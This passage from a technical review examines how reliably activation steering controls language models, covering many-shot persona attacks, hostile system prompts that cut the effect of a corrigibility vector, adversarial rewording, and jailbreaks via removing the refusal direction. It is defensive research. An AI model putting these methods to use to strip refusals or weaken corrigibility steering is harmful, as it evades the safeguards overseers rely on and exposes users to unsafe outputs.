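Steering delays the switch but does not prevent it, because the evidence term keeps growing as long as the attacker can paste in more text. Each unit of steering forces the attacker to add more examples than the one before, with 28 for the first, 36 for the second and 44 for the third. But the operator can't raise the strength forever. To keep this imaginary model from switching at 1,000 examples, the operator would need a strength of about −12.8, and real models stop behaving predictably long before an equivalent point.

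The switch is also fairly sudden. Without steering, the unwanted behaviour appears in 2% of answers after 4 examples, 12% after 16 and 88% after 64. Testing the model with only a handful of examples would therefore give little cause for concern.

The conclusion that steering only delays the switch applies to steering that adds a fixed amount. Marshall and colleagues object to plain addition, which in this formula leaves the term g·N^(1−α) in place. They instead set the activation's component along the chosen direction to a known value. Under Bigelow and colleagues' assumptions, this would fix w·h, and therefore L, however many examples came before. In a real model, it would work only if the examples affected the answer solely through that direction at that layer, and if later layers did not bring the examples' influence back.

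### An unchanged shift can leave the unsafe answer on top

In every row of the table, moving one column to the right lowers the log-odds by exactly 2, but the effect on behaviour varies widely. With 64 examples, the first unit of steering cuts the unwanted behaviour from 88% to 50%. With 144 examples, it cuts the behaviour only from 99.8% to 98%, a difference a user would not notice.

The shift that steering causes and the resulting behaviour are therefore separate measurements, and people who disagree about whether steering "holds" may be talking about different ones. A researcher who compares log-odds with and without steering could correctly report that 144 examples did not weaken the vector, while an operator who looks at the answers would also be correct to report that the defence failed.

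Percentage points can also make an effect look negligible when it isn't. With no examples, steering lowers the rate of bad answers from 0.2% to 0.03%. Over a million conversations, that would reduce the number of bad answers from about 2,500 to about 340.

### The experiments

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on five sets of statements, each tied to a particular outlook: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism, and the belief that life has no meaning. The model had to answer yes or no to whether it would make each statement. For half the statements, the answer that fitted the outlook was "no", so a model could not score well by agreeing with everything.

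Each prompt contained up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered in character, followed by the test question. For each number of exchanges, the researchers drew 100 random sequences and averaged the probability that the model gave to the persona's answer. They repeated this at steering strengths from −10 to 10, using a difference-in-means vector at the single layer where steering worked best.

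They then fitted a, b, g and α separately for each model and persona. To check the fit, they left out about three neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicted the results at those strengths from the rest. Across the whole grid of strengths and example counts, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.98 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B. For the crossover point N*, the correlations were 0.97, 0.91 and 0.97.

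The formula also fitted Llama 3.1 70B, again with a correlation of 0.98. This model took on the personas after only a few examples, while the smaller ones often needed more. For traits that models readily claim, such as an interest in science, the correlation fell to 0.87. The correlation was 0.96 in a task without personas, where the examples taught the model to swap the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" on financial news.

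These are impressive figures for a formula with four parameters, though the whole-grid correlations somewhat overstate how well it works. The models adopted the persona quickly, so much of the grid lies on a plateau near 100%, where any reasonable curve would fit well. Predicting the crossover is a harder test, and the formula did well there too. But most of the strengths left out of the fitting lay between strengths that were included, and no example counts were left out. The experiments therefore don't show that someone could measure a model's responses to 30 examples and predict its responses to 1,000.

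Bigelow and colleagues also fit the formula to averages over 100 sequences, and they say it describes averages better than individual results. A model with an N* of 36 may therefore still be vulnerable to some prompts with 20 examples. An attacker can try many sets of examples and keep the one that works best.

### Where the formula stops working

The steady relation between strength and log-odds held only over a limited range. In Llama 3.1 8B, it held for strengths from −3 to 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and from −1.5 to 1.5 for the two nihilistic personas. Outside these ranges, the probability of the persona's answer moved toward 50%, even after a long run of examples. An operator who steers too hard against a persona could make its answer more common than without steering. If the limit in the invented example were also −3, the best achievable N* would be 144.

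Steering had no clear effect on some models, including Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that such a model may represent the trait non-linearly or only weakly, or that their method may have failed to find the right vector. The formula doesn't predict which models will respond.

Bigelow and colleagues built nearly all their vectors from single questions with no preceding examples. In a side experiment, they used questions that followed other examples in character. The direction changed abruptly as soon as one example preceded the question, and vectors made this way had a weaker effect at equal length. If one direction represented the persona in every context, the two kinds of vector should have been nearly parallel. The researchers have no explanation for the change. The result suggests that the direction they steer along is partly specific to short prompts.

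A bigger doubt is that the formula predicts a one-word yes/no answer, which is easier to steer than a paragraph. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested how far results from two-choice questions carry over to free text in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Raj chose steering strengths meant to lower scores on standard knowledge and reasoning tests by no more than three percentage points. A language model then rated replies to 24 open questions per behaviour from 0 to 4.

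The effect of steering carried over for sycophancy, whose average rating was 1.35 with steering against it, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with steering toward it. For refusal, steering against it lowered the rating from 2.62 to 2.25, but steering toward it gave 2.51, slightly below the unsteered level. For hallucination, steering in either direction raised the rating from 1.86 to about 2.08. No human checked the judge's ratings, and the set of questions was small, so differences of about a tenth of a point may be noise. Still, a formula fitted to two-choice answers would have predicted more refusals with steering toward refusal, and the rating did not rise.

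Personality traits may also be an easy case. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering scored about as well as prompting on personality traits (90.8 to 87.9 on Llama 3.1 8B), but far worse when the target was a public figure (51.4 to 89.1) or a stock character type (67.1 to 88.7). The paper's explanation is that a vector can amplify a disposition but does not easily supply knowledge or a whole identity. For such targets, there may be no steering strength that matches a given prompt, which would make a common scale much less useful in practice.

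### Steering under supportive and hostile system prompts

The formula does not directly cover a plain instruction such as "never let anyone change your goals", but it can naturally be extended by treating the instruction as a fixed piece of evidence that adds its own constant to L. Steering should then shift the log-odds by the same amount with or without the instruction.

Panickssery and colleagues tested every combination of steering and system prompt, which allows a rough check of this view. The table shows how much a steering strength of 1 raised the log-odds of each behaviour in Llama 2 13B Chat, calculated from their average probabilities. A supportive prompt asks for the behaviour and a hostile one asks for its opposite.

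| Behaviour | No system prompt | Supportive prompt | Hostile prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival instinct | +1.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Coordination with other AIs | +0.8 | +0.8 | +1.0 |
| Hallucination | +1.1 | +1.8 | +0.9 |
| Preference for immediate reward | +0.7 | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Corrigibility | +1.3 | +1.3 | +0.2 |
| Refusal | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Sycophancy | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

If the effects of prompts and steering added up, the three numbers in each row would be equal. They are equal for survival instinct and nearly equal for coordination. For corrigibility, the hostile prompt removed most of the vector's effect, even when measured in log-odds. For refusal, steering on top of a supportive prompt lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.92. The sycophancy vector pushed slightly in the wrong direction under all three conditions, so the steering itself failed in that row.

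With only 50 questions per behaviour, differences of a few tenths could be due to chance. The log-odds of an average also differ from the average of the log-odds, so a few questions whose answers change completely can distort the result. Still, the drop for corrigibility from 1.3 to 0.2 is large, and corrigibility is the listed behaviour that a safety team would most want to protect from a hostile instruction.

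A team that wants less survival instinct would subtract the vector instead, and the opposing prompt would then be the one that asks for the behaviour. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 9B in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, so there are figures for two models. The next table covers the two unwanted behaviours for which the supportive prompt clearly raised the score in both models. It leaves out corrigibility, which the prompt also raised in both, because a safety team would want more of it. The last column shows what the steered model would have scored under the prompt if steering had shifted the log-odds by the same amount as it did without the prompt.

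| Model and behaviour | Steering, no prompt | Steering, with a prompt asking for the behaviour | Score if effects added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, survival instinct | 0.35 to 0.28 | 0.52 to 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Llama 2 13B, immediate reward | 0.49 to 0.44 | 0.81 to 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 2 9B, survival instinct | 0.67 to 0.35 | 0.91 to 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B, immediate reward | 0.24 to 0.17 | 0.99 to 0.44 | 0.98 |

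Steering did much better here than it would have if its effect and the prompt's simply added together. For survival instinct, the steered models scored almost the same with and without the opposing prompt, as if steering had cancelled the prompt's effect. One possible reason is that the scores have a floor. If a model always gives the same answer to some questions, for instance because it favours the letter A, steering can't lower the average much when there is no prompt, and its full effect shows only when a prompt has raised the score. Another possible reason is that the prompt works largely through the direction that the steering vector subtracts.

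Pham and colleagues tried strengths of −1 and −2 and reported the lower score, so the two Gemma comparisons may use different strengths. The labels on their printed survival-instinct prompts also seem to be swapped, since the prompt labelled positive tells the model not to care about survival. Scores rise under the positive label, so the table follows the scores rather than the printed wording.

On Gemma with no system prompt, ordinary difference-in-means steering raised the corrigibility score from 0.44 to 0.79, an increase of 1.6 in log-odds. The hostile prompt reduced the unsteered score to 0.00, and steering raised it to 0.28. Since a score that rounds to 0.00 is below 0.005, the log-odds rose by more than 4. Steering therefore had a far larger effect in log-odds under the hostile prompt, but the average score still favoured the model refusing correction. In Llama 2, the same kind of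 prompt had almost eliminated the shift. Simple addition predicts the same shift in log-odds with or without the hostile prompt, so the two results contradict it in opposite directions.

Pham and colleagues were promoting their own method, which multiplies each activation by a large random matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, adds a difference in means computed in this bigger space, and maps the result back. It is meant to capture differences between two groups of examples that their averages don't show. Under the hostile prompt it raised corrigibility to 0.43, better than 0.28 but still below one half. A third method, which steers through a sparse set of learned features, reached only 0.01. It also left the preference for immediate reward at 0.96 under the prompt instructing the model to favor it, whereas ordinary steering lowered it to 0.44. How far a vector can offset a prompt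 evidently depends on how researchers made the vector, as well as on its strength.

Steering in the same direction as a written instruction can also be useful in practice. Heyman and Vandeputte tested this on formatting instructions, such as writing in a set number of sections. A trained vector, added equally at every token at one layer, did little by itself in three of four models. In Gemma 2 9B, it raised the share of instructions followed from 11.4% to 13.4%. Added to a written instruction, the same kind of vector raised the share from 85.7% to 91.5%, and in the other three models the gains were between 6 and 16 points. A common scale explains some of this, because the same shift in log-odds changes the percentage less near 0% than near the middle. But in Gemma 2 9B the log-odds shift was about three times as large with the instruction as without it, so the two seem to have reinforced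 each other. The combination also made the writing slightly less coherent in all four models.

### Prompting as a change in activations

Bigelow and colleagues compare prompts and steering by their effects on the answer, while Heyman and Vandeputte compare them inside the model, by how an instruction changes the activation at each token of a reply. Any prompt can therefore count as steering, though the model computes a new "vector" at every token.

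A prompt is equivalent to ordinary steering only if this difference has the same direction and size at every token. The size clearly varies, since the sycophancy prompt had its largest effect at sentence boundaries and at places where the reply could turn either toward flattery or away from it. The direction was consistent enough for personality traits, but for several kinds of formatting instruction, no single direction reproduced the change.

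They also measured how closely steering imitates a prompt in Llama 3.2 3B. At the layer where they added a constant vector, the activations were farther from the prompted ones than they were without steering. The gap narrowed in later layers, and the way the effect varied in strength across tokens began to resemble that of a prompt. So the model partly turned the constant vector into something like the effect of an instruction.

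Imitating the prompt more closely made steering more effective. Heyman and Vandeputte trained a small function that sets the steering strength at each token based on the activation there, and tested it on three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination). They compared methods at the coherence that prompting achieved. In Llama 3.1 8B, prompting scored 95.7 out of 100 for expressing the trait. At one layer, a difference-in-means vector with a constant strength scored 30.2, and a trained vector with a varying strength scored 74.7. Steering at every layer scored 96.4 with varying strengths and 91.3 with constant strengths, so a varying strength is not essential for traits like these.

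This is compatible with the formula as far as it has been tested, because a yes/no answer depends on a single token, so the strength cannot vary between tokens. In a longer reply, if an opposing prompt pushes hardest at the few tokens where the reply can turn toward compliance, and the steering vector pushes equally at every token, the prompt could prevail at those few tokens even when the vector's total push is larger. Raising the vector's constant strength would then damage the rest of the text before it overcame the prompt at those tokens. This remains a prediction, because nobody in these experiments measured steering and an opposing prompt token by token in the same reply.

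The same approach can measure the pressure a user exerts. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes a vector made from pairs of prompts that ask the same question, one neutral and one in which the user suggests a wrong answer. The vector represents the user's pressure as the average difference between the two prompts' activations at the last token. If pressure and steering lay on one line, subtracting this vector should restore the correct answer. Rather than assume this, the paper tries both adding and subtracting it on a separate set of questions and keeps the strength that most favours the correct answer over the suggested one.

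## The view that steering vectors are unreliable before anyone opposes them

If a steering vector fails on many ordinary questions, researchers testing it under attack can blame the attack for failures that would have happened anyway. The Llama 2 results included one such case, in which the sycophancy vector pushed slightly the wrong way whether or not a system prompt opposed it. On this view, such failures are common. They would also limit any trade-off between steering and prompts, because strengthening a push in the wrong direction doesn't correct it.

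Much of the evidence goes back to *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024), which tested difference-in-means vectors on 40 datasets and two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. Earlier work had mostly reported averages over many questions, but Tan and colleagues also looked at each question separately.

### Inputs that steering moves the wrong way

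Most of the datasets held 1,000 questions written by a language model, on traits ranging from an interest in music to a willingness to manipulate people. Each question had two possible answers, one of which matched the trait. Tan and colleagues measured the log-odds of the matching answer at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. They call the slope of this line steerability. With m for the strength and L(m) for the log-odds at that strength, it is:

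steerability = [sum of m × L(m) over the seven strengths] / 7

The 7 in the denominator is the sum of the squared strengths, which is also the number of strengths. A steerability of 1 means that each unit of strength adds 1 to the log-odds, enough to raise an answer's probability from 50% to 73%. This slope corresponds to *a* in the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, who assume that it is the same for every prompt.

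In these tests, steerability varied widely between questions about the same trait, and for every trait it was negative on some questions. Negative steerability means that the vector makes the intended behaviour less likely, and inputs where this happens are called anti-steerable. On several datasets, nearly half of the inputs were anti-steerable.

Average steerability described some datasets better than others. On a corrigibility dataset, most questions clustered around a high steerability, but on the dataset about preferring immediate rewards, they formed two separate clusters, so the average described neither.

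When Tan and colleagues searched all the layers again for the worst datasets, the best layer was almost always the one they had already used, so a badly chosen layer does not explain the weak results. Datasets that were harder to steer in one model also tended to be harder to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77, even though the two models differ in size, architecture and training. Steerability therefore seems to depend more on the behaviour and the questions about it than on the model.

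### The letter of the answer matters

Part of the variation comes from how the answers were labelled. The answer that matched the trait was sometimes A and sometimes B, and the vector often worked better for one letter than the other. Steering was more effective on the corrigibility dataset when the matching answer was B, and on a dataset about self-awareness when it was A. For yes/no questions, the effect also depended on whether "yes" or "no" matched the trait.

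Tan and colleagues balanced the answer letters when they made the vectors, but this did not remove the problem. Correcting for a model's general bias toward A would not remove it either, because that changes the log-odds before steering, not the slope. The letters and words explained much of the variation on some datasets but left most of it unexplained on others.

Some of this unreliability may come from the multiple-choice test format, since free-text replies have no answer letters. But the letters are only the easiest irrelevant feature to check. If a vector's effect depends on whether the safe answer is labeled A or B, it may also depend on other details of the prompt that nobody has thought to vary.

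### Making a vector under one instruction and using it under another

An operator applies a steering vector in conversations whose instructions they did not foresee when they made it. Tan and colleagues simulated this by adding a supportive or contrary sentence to the prompt. For the dataset on whether the model believes humans are watching it, the supportive sentence was "You believe you are not being watched by humans", and the contrary one left out "not". The sentence either replaced the default system message or came just before the user's question.

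They tested four changes of prompt. In two, they made the vector under the default prompt and used it when the user's message supported or opposed the behaviour. In the other two, they made the vector under a system message supporting the behaviour and used it with a user message opposing the behaviour, or the reverse. Judging by the printed prompts, the test conversations in these last two went back to the default system message, so the two instructions never appeared together. The experiment therefore tests how well a vector carries over to a contrary instruction, and provides less evidence about what happens when an operator and a user give conflicting instructions in the same conversation.

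Steerability fell on average when the prompt changed, more for Qwen than for Llama. The rank correlation between steerability before and after the change was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, so vectors that worked well under one prompt tended to work well under another. The correlation does not measure how much steerability fell, since it would be 1 even if every vector lost exactly half its effect. In both models, some vectors did much better or much worse than their original steerability suggested, and Qwen had more of these exceptions.

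To see whether a vector had suffered from the move, Tan and colleagues compared it with one made under the new prompt:

relative steerability = (slope with the original vector) / (slope with a vector made under the new prompt)

Both slopes are measured under the new prompt, so the ratio would stay at 1 if an opposing instruction weakened every vector equally. A low ratio means that a better vector existed for the new prompt than the one the operator was using.

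The ratio tended to be lower when the new prompt had changed the unsteered model's behaviour more, but the correlation was weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). The more two prompts differed in their effect on the model, the less similar the directions of the vectors made under them were, and this correlation was stronger (−0.63 and −0.86).

This is a problem for safety, where the conditions usually differ in this way. An operator makes a refusal vector from ordinary requests, which the model already tends to handle well, but needs it most when a jailbreak has made the model behave very differently. The operator could make the vector under the jailbreak instead, but would have to know the jailbreak beforehand. Such vectors may also be weaker, as Bigelow and colleagues found when they made vectors from questions that followed examples of the unwanted persona.

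### Why one direction may not fit every example

A difference in means works well on every example only if the examples' individual differences point in roughly the same direction. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether variation in these directions explains the failures, using 36 of the same datasets and Llama 2 7B Chat. They made each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. Steering moved about a third of all answers the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% on the best dataset to 50% on the worst.

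The two-number activations from earlier show how this can happen. Suppose the behaviour changes the activation by (2, 0) in two thirds of the examples and by (−2, 0) in the other third. The average difference is about (0.67, 0), a third as long as each individual difference. Steering with a strength of 1 moves the majority only a third of the way to the behaviour and moves the minority away from it. A strength of 3 moves the majority all the way, but also moves the minority three times as far in the wrong direction.

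*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis, found signs of this cancellation in real activations. The individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector on the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long on the least steerable.

The other property that predicted success was how cleanly the examples with and without the behaviour separated along the steering direction. Braun measured this with the discriminability index from signal detection theory:

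d′ = |difference between the two group averages| / √(average of the two groups' variances)

If the group averages are 2 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily, so adding the same steering vector can move one activation into the other group but leave another well short of it. Datasets with a higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

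Braun then tested whether better examples would help, making vectors in seven ways that differed in whether they used an instruction to show the behaviour, five worked examples, or an answer already filled in. The resulting vectors often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) between 0.07 and 0.86. None was clearly best, and all moved between 29% and 43% of answers the wrong way. Braun concluded that the unreliability comes from how the model represents the behaviour, and that better training data can't resolve it.

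The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. Instructions and worked examples made the individual differences agree much more closely but did not make steering more reliable, so agreement alone can't make steering reliable. The differences may have agreed only because they all contained the effect of the same added instruction. Braun also acknowledges that the link between geometry and success is a correlation. The experiments tested one model at one layer, mostly at one steering strength, and asked for answers of a single letter or word.

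### Which behaviours respond to steering

The effect of steering on free-text replies also varies greatly by behaviour. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, with a language model grading the replies. Steering matched prompting on personality traits but fell far behind it on public figures. On undesirable traits such as deception and sycophancy, steering scored 71.3 out of 100, about the same as prompting at 69.4. On hallucination, steering beat prompting by more than 60 points. On formatting, steering could produce double spacing but often did worse than a written instruction at producing capital letters.

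An attacker with access to the activations could use these results. They are weaker evidence for a defender, because Bas and Novak steered toward the undesirable traits and a defender would steer away from them. Steering in the two directions need not have opposite effects. In Raj's tests, steering either toward or away from hallucination slightly increased it.

Steering also made the replies less relevant and less coherent. Average relevance was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two models that Bas and Novak prompted instead, and coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3. These averages seem to include steering strengths well beyond the useful range. As the strength rose, the trait became more pronounced and then faded, while relevance and coherence fell throughout.

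Bas and Novak found no link between the separation of their examples and how well steering worked, with a correlation of −0.05 across the 50 behaviours. This seems to contradict Braun, but Braun divided the gap between the groups by their spread, while Bas and Novak used only a gap, which they describe as a difference in activations in one place and a difference in trait scores in another. Their result is a reason not to rely on the size of a vector, but it doesn't show whether d′ works for free text.

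Another predictor of whether steering will work concerns the later layers, which have to turn the altered activation into words. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) passed activations from intermediate layers straight to the model's output step and counted how often the most probable next word was correct. Across 24 pairs of concepts in five models, the share of correct words predicted how far steering could raise a chosen word's probability, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.91. For continents, the share reached 0.70 and steering raised the chosen word's probability by 77 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B, while for odd and even numbers the share stayed below 0.05 and steering had almost no effect.

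A model can also hold information in a form that this kind of steering does not affect. For questions about capital cities in Gemma 2 2B, a small trained network recovered every answer from the activations, but the output step recovered at most 28% of them. At the middle layer, where many researchers steer by default, the output step recovered none of the answers and steering had no effect.

Billa's measure requires one-word answers, so it can't be applied directly to honesty or refusal. It predicted differences between concepts only after Billa matched their question formats and numbers of possible answers. Without that matching, the correlation was only 0.18. Refusal may be one of the easier targets, because harmful and harmless requests separated almost perfectly at the middle layer of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and steering worked there.

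### Rewording the question

In *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, Le and Le (2026) tested whether a steering vector still works after small changes to the question. They used yes/no questions about six personas, five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, and four ways of finding the steering direction. An automated attack ranked the words in each question by how much deleting each one lowered the steered model's probability of giving the persona's answer. It then replaced the most influential words with synonyms, misspellings or words suggested by another language model, and a similarity check rejected replacements that changed the meaning too much. The attack stopped once the probability fell below 30%.

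After the attack, the average probability was about 25% or lower in nearly every setting, but the stopping rule produces much of this apparent collapse. Le and Le also did not run the same attack on the unsteered models, which might have been just as vulnerable. In the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the average probability of the conscientious answer was 94% without steering and 93% with a difference-in-means vector. Steering had contributed nothing there, so when the attack reduced the probability to 14%, it overrode the model's existing tendency to give that answer.

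Their measure of directional robustness is fairer. It compares the steered and unsteered models on the same wording and counts how often steering makes the persona's answer more likely. The table gives the results for difference in means.

| Model | Persona | Steering helped, original wording | Steering helped, after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Religious | 81% | 54% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Conscientious | 97% | 52% |
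| Llama 3.2 3B | Self-improving | 88% | 45% |
| Qwen3 14B | Religious | 53% | 48% |
| Qwen3 14B | Conscientious | 90% | 41% |
| Qwen3 14B | Self-improving | 81% | 33% |
| Qwen3 30B | Religious | 63% | 46% |
| Qwen3 30B | Conscientious | 49% | 50% |
| Qwen3 30B | Self-improving | 62% | 50% |

The largest drop with any method was 64 percentage points, from 74% to 10%. It occurred in Qwen3 14B on the self-improvement persona, with a vector along the axis of greatest variation.

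Several of the figures were poor before the attack. In the largest model, steering helped on half to two thirds of the questions as originally worded. A vector that only pushed the model toward "Yes" would help half the time if "Yes" was the right answer to half the questions, so a figure near 50% may mean the vector has little to do with the persona. The larger drops, in the two smaller models, are better evidence that wording matters. But the attack selected wordings on which the steered model did badly, so it favoured wordings where steering helps little or not at all. Ordinary typos aren't selected this way, so the last column is closer to a worst case than to everyday use.

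Le and Le also measured how often rewording weakened steering by any amount. In the main results, this happened on 45% to 98% of questions. Random changes would weaken steering about half the time, so only the higher figures are good evidence that rewording tends to weaken it. In the 30-billion-parameter model, no figure exceeded 70%.

Rewording the questions used to make the vector also changed the choice of layer. Le and Le chose layers with LayerNavigator, which scores each one by how well the examples separate and how consistent their differences are, much the same properties that Braun studied. After rewording, the chosen layer moved by up to 20 positions, although they give the maximum as 17 in their summary. The very large moves occurred with vectors along the axis of greatest variation. With difference in means, the average move was less than 7 positions in each of the main results.

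A user can't cause this problem, because the operator supplies the examples. But two operators who word their examples differently could end up steering at different layers. In the larger models, vectors made from reworded examples did work somewhat better on reworded questions, though LayerNavigator often didn't select the layer where they worked best.

### Better vectors and free-text scoring

A defender of steering can reply that many of these failures come from a crude method of computing the vectors and an artificial test. Wu and colleagues' trained vectors did far better than difference in means on a free-text benchmark. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Steering Signals Come From* that, even without such training, the text from which researchers take the activations makes a large difference.

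They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 20 targets, including mentioning coffee, sounding angry, refusing, and giving readable nonsense. The source text contained a prompt asking for the behaviour, an answer showing it, or both. From each text they took either the activation at the last token or the average over all tokens. A steered reply counted as successful only if it showed the target behaviour and was still readable. The average success rates were:

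| Source text | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The best source of steering vectors was the activation just before a reply, when the text contained no example of the behaviour. Ye and colleagues explain that this activation represents what the model is about to do, which is more useful for steering than what it has already written. When they projected the "about to act" direction out of vectors averaged over prompts and answers, success in Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.521 to 0.305.

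This is relevant to the earlier failures because Tan and colleagues read activations at an answer letter that was already in the text. The closest match in Ye and colleagues' table, the last token of a prompt with its answer, was one of the weaker sources. However, Braun also tried reading activations just before the answer, after an instruction to show the behaviour, and found no improvement. Several differences between the two experiments could explain the conflicting results. Ye and colleagues graded whole replies and searched for the best layer and strength for each source, while Braun scored single-token answers at a fixed layer and strength. Braun's test questions also had the same format as the filled-in examples, which may have favoured the vectors made from those examples.

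Ye and colleagues improved the vectors further by removing what the source text shared with ordinary text. One prompt asked for answers about dogs, gave examples, and ended with an unfinished reply, "I feel less stressed with my". They subtracted the activation produced by the last question and unfinished reply alone, which left mainly the effect of the earlier request for answers about dogs. Compared with subtracting ordinary contrasting examples, this raised average success from 0.601 to 0.863 in Gemma 2 9B, from 0.584 to 0.725 in Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.348 to 0.546 in Llama 3.1 8B.

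So Braun was probably too pessimistic about what better source material can do. But even in the best Llama result, nearly half of the replies lacked the target behaviour or were unreadable. These scores also come from the best layer and strength for each vector, which an operator might not find in advance. A success rate doesn't distinguish a reply that moved too little from one that moved the wrong way, so it can't show whether better vectors reduce the share of anti-steerable inputs, which are the more serious problem for a safeguard.

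Free-text scoring removes the bias toward answer letters, but not the large differences between behaviours that Bas and Novak found.

The improved vectors reduce one of the worries about changing prompts. Ye and colleagues built vectors from activations on prompts that strongly encouraged a behaviour, then used them on neutral questions, where the model would not normally show it. The vectors often worked, despite the large difference between the two settings. But the test questions did not argue against the behaviour, so the experiment doesn't establish whether these vectors would work against an opposing prompt any better than the ones Tan and colleagues tested.

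## Steering toward refusal under jailbreaks and informed attackers

Jailbreaks directly oppose steering toward refusal, and the three views predict different outcomes. If steering outlasts prompts, a refusal vector should stop jailbreaks that get past a written safety instruction, and knowing about the vector should barely help an attacker. If steering and prompts share one scale, a strong enough vector should stop any fixed collection of jailbreaks. But a vector that strong should also make the model refuse harmless requests, and an attacker who keeps searching should eventually find text that outweighs it. If steering vectors are unreliable, some harmful requests should get through at any usable strength, even when the attacker knows nothing about the defence.

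### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, turned refusal on and off in 13 open-weight chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, by editing a single direction in their activations. For each model, they recorded activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at the template tokens between the instruction and the reply. At every layer and each of these positions, they computed the difference between the two sets' mean activations. They tested the resulting vectors on 64 further instructions and kept the one that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, while otherwise changing the model's behaviour as little as possible.

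The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. They largely stopped refusing when the refusal direction was projected out at every layer and token. Adding the direction at one layer made them refuse harmless requests too. A steered Gemma model declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying the information "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

The yoga reply follows from how researchers make the vector. They subtract the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, so adding the vector makes the activation of any request resemble that of a harmful request. *AlphaSteer* reports that on Llama 3.1 8B, a plain refusal vector blocked all 700 jailbreak prompts in the test but reduced the share of harmless XSTest questions that the model answered from 92.4% to 4%.

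Some vectors target jailbreaks more selectively. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes a refusal direction derived from extra safety training. Adding it to the original Qwen3 8B made the model refuse more jailbreaks as the strength rose. False refusals of harmless prompts stayed near zero up to a strength of 5 and reached about 21% only at the strongest setting. Perhaps jailbroken requests start closer to refusal than harmless ones, so moderate steering makes the model refuse only the jailbreaks.

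Treating refusal as a single direction is also a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals for lack of ability, and found that they differed. But steering along any of them gave the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, so choosing a different one does not avoid the trade-off. *Minionese* (2026) reviews work that found families of directions that control refusal, and a direction for recognising harm that is separate from the one for refusing.

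Arditi and colleagues found that a system prompt could partly counteract an activation edit in some models. They edited the models' weights to remove the refusal direction, which is equivalent to projecting it out everywhere, and gave the models 159 harmful requests. In Llama 2 7B, this attack succeeded on 79.9% of the requests without a system prompt, but on only 22.6% with the model's default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the rates were 62.9% and 4.4%. The system prompt made hardly any difference for Qwen models, whose default prompt contains little about safety. Arditi and colleagues doubt that the wording of the prompts fully explains the difference between the Llama 2 and Qwen models. A defender faces the reverse situation, steering toward safety against a harmful prompt. Still, Llama 2 could evidently refuse some requests without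 the direction that the edit had removed.

### What steering changes inside the model

Attention scores set how much the model draws on each earlier token, and values carry the information it draws from that token. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) tested whether a refusal vector works through the scores or the values, using three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They steered toward refusal on harmless requests and away from refusal on harmful ones.

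To test how much steering depends on attention scores, they ran the model without steering for each token of the reply, stored its attention scores, and made the steered model use them. Steering lost 8.83% of its effect on average. When they froze the values in the same way, it lost 64%. In Llama 3.2 3B, steering toward refusal normally left the model complying with 3% of harmless requests. It complied with 14% when the scores were frozen and 99% when the values were frozen, as it would without steering.

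With a refusal vector, the model therefore attends to mostly the same text but takes different information from it. Wang and colleagues found that steered models attended more to the harmful question inside a jailbreak. If attention scores matter as little under a jailbreak as they did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, this extra attention accompanied the refusals but did not cause most of them. This is a guess, because Cheng and colleagues tested only plain requests.

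They also treated each model as a network of connections between its attention units and other components, and looked for the smallest part that could reproduce the effect of steering. About 10% of the connections after the steered layer recovered 85% of the effect, while the rest alone recovered almost nothing. In two of the models, they compared the difference-in-means vector with two kinds of trained vector. The vectors pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42, but worked through largely the same connections. This may be why different methods of making the vector have similar trade-offs. It could also mean that an attack that interferes with one refusal vector would interfere with others, although nobody has tested that here.

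### Turning up a single feature

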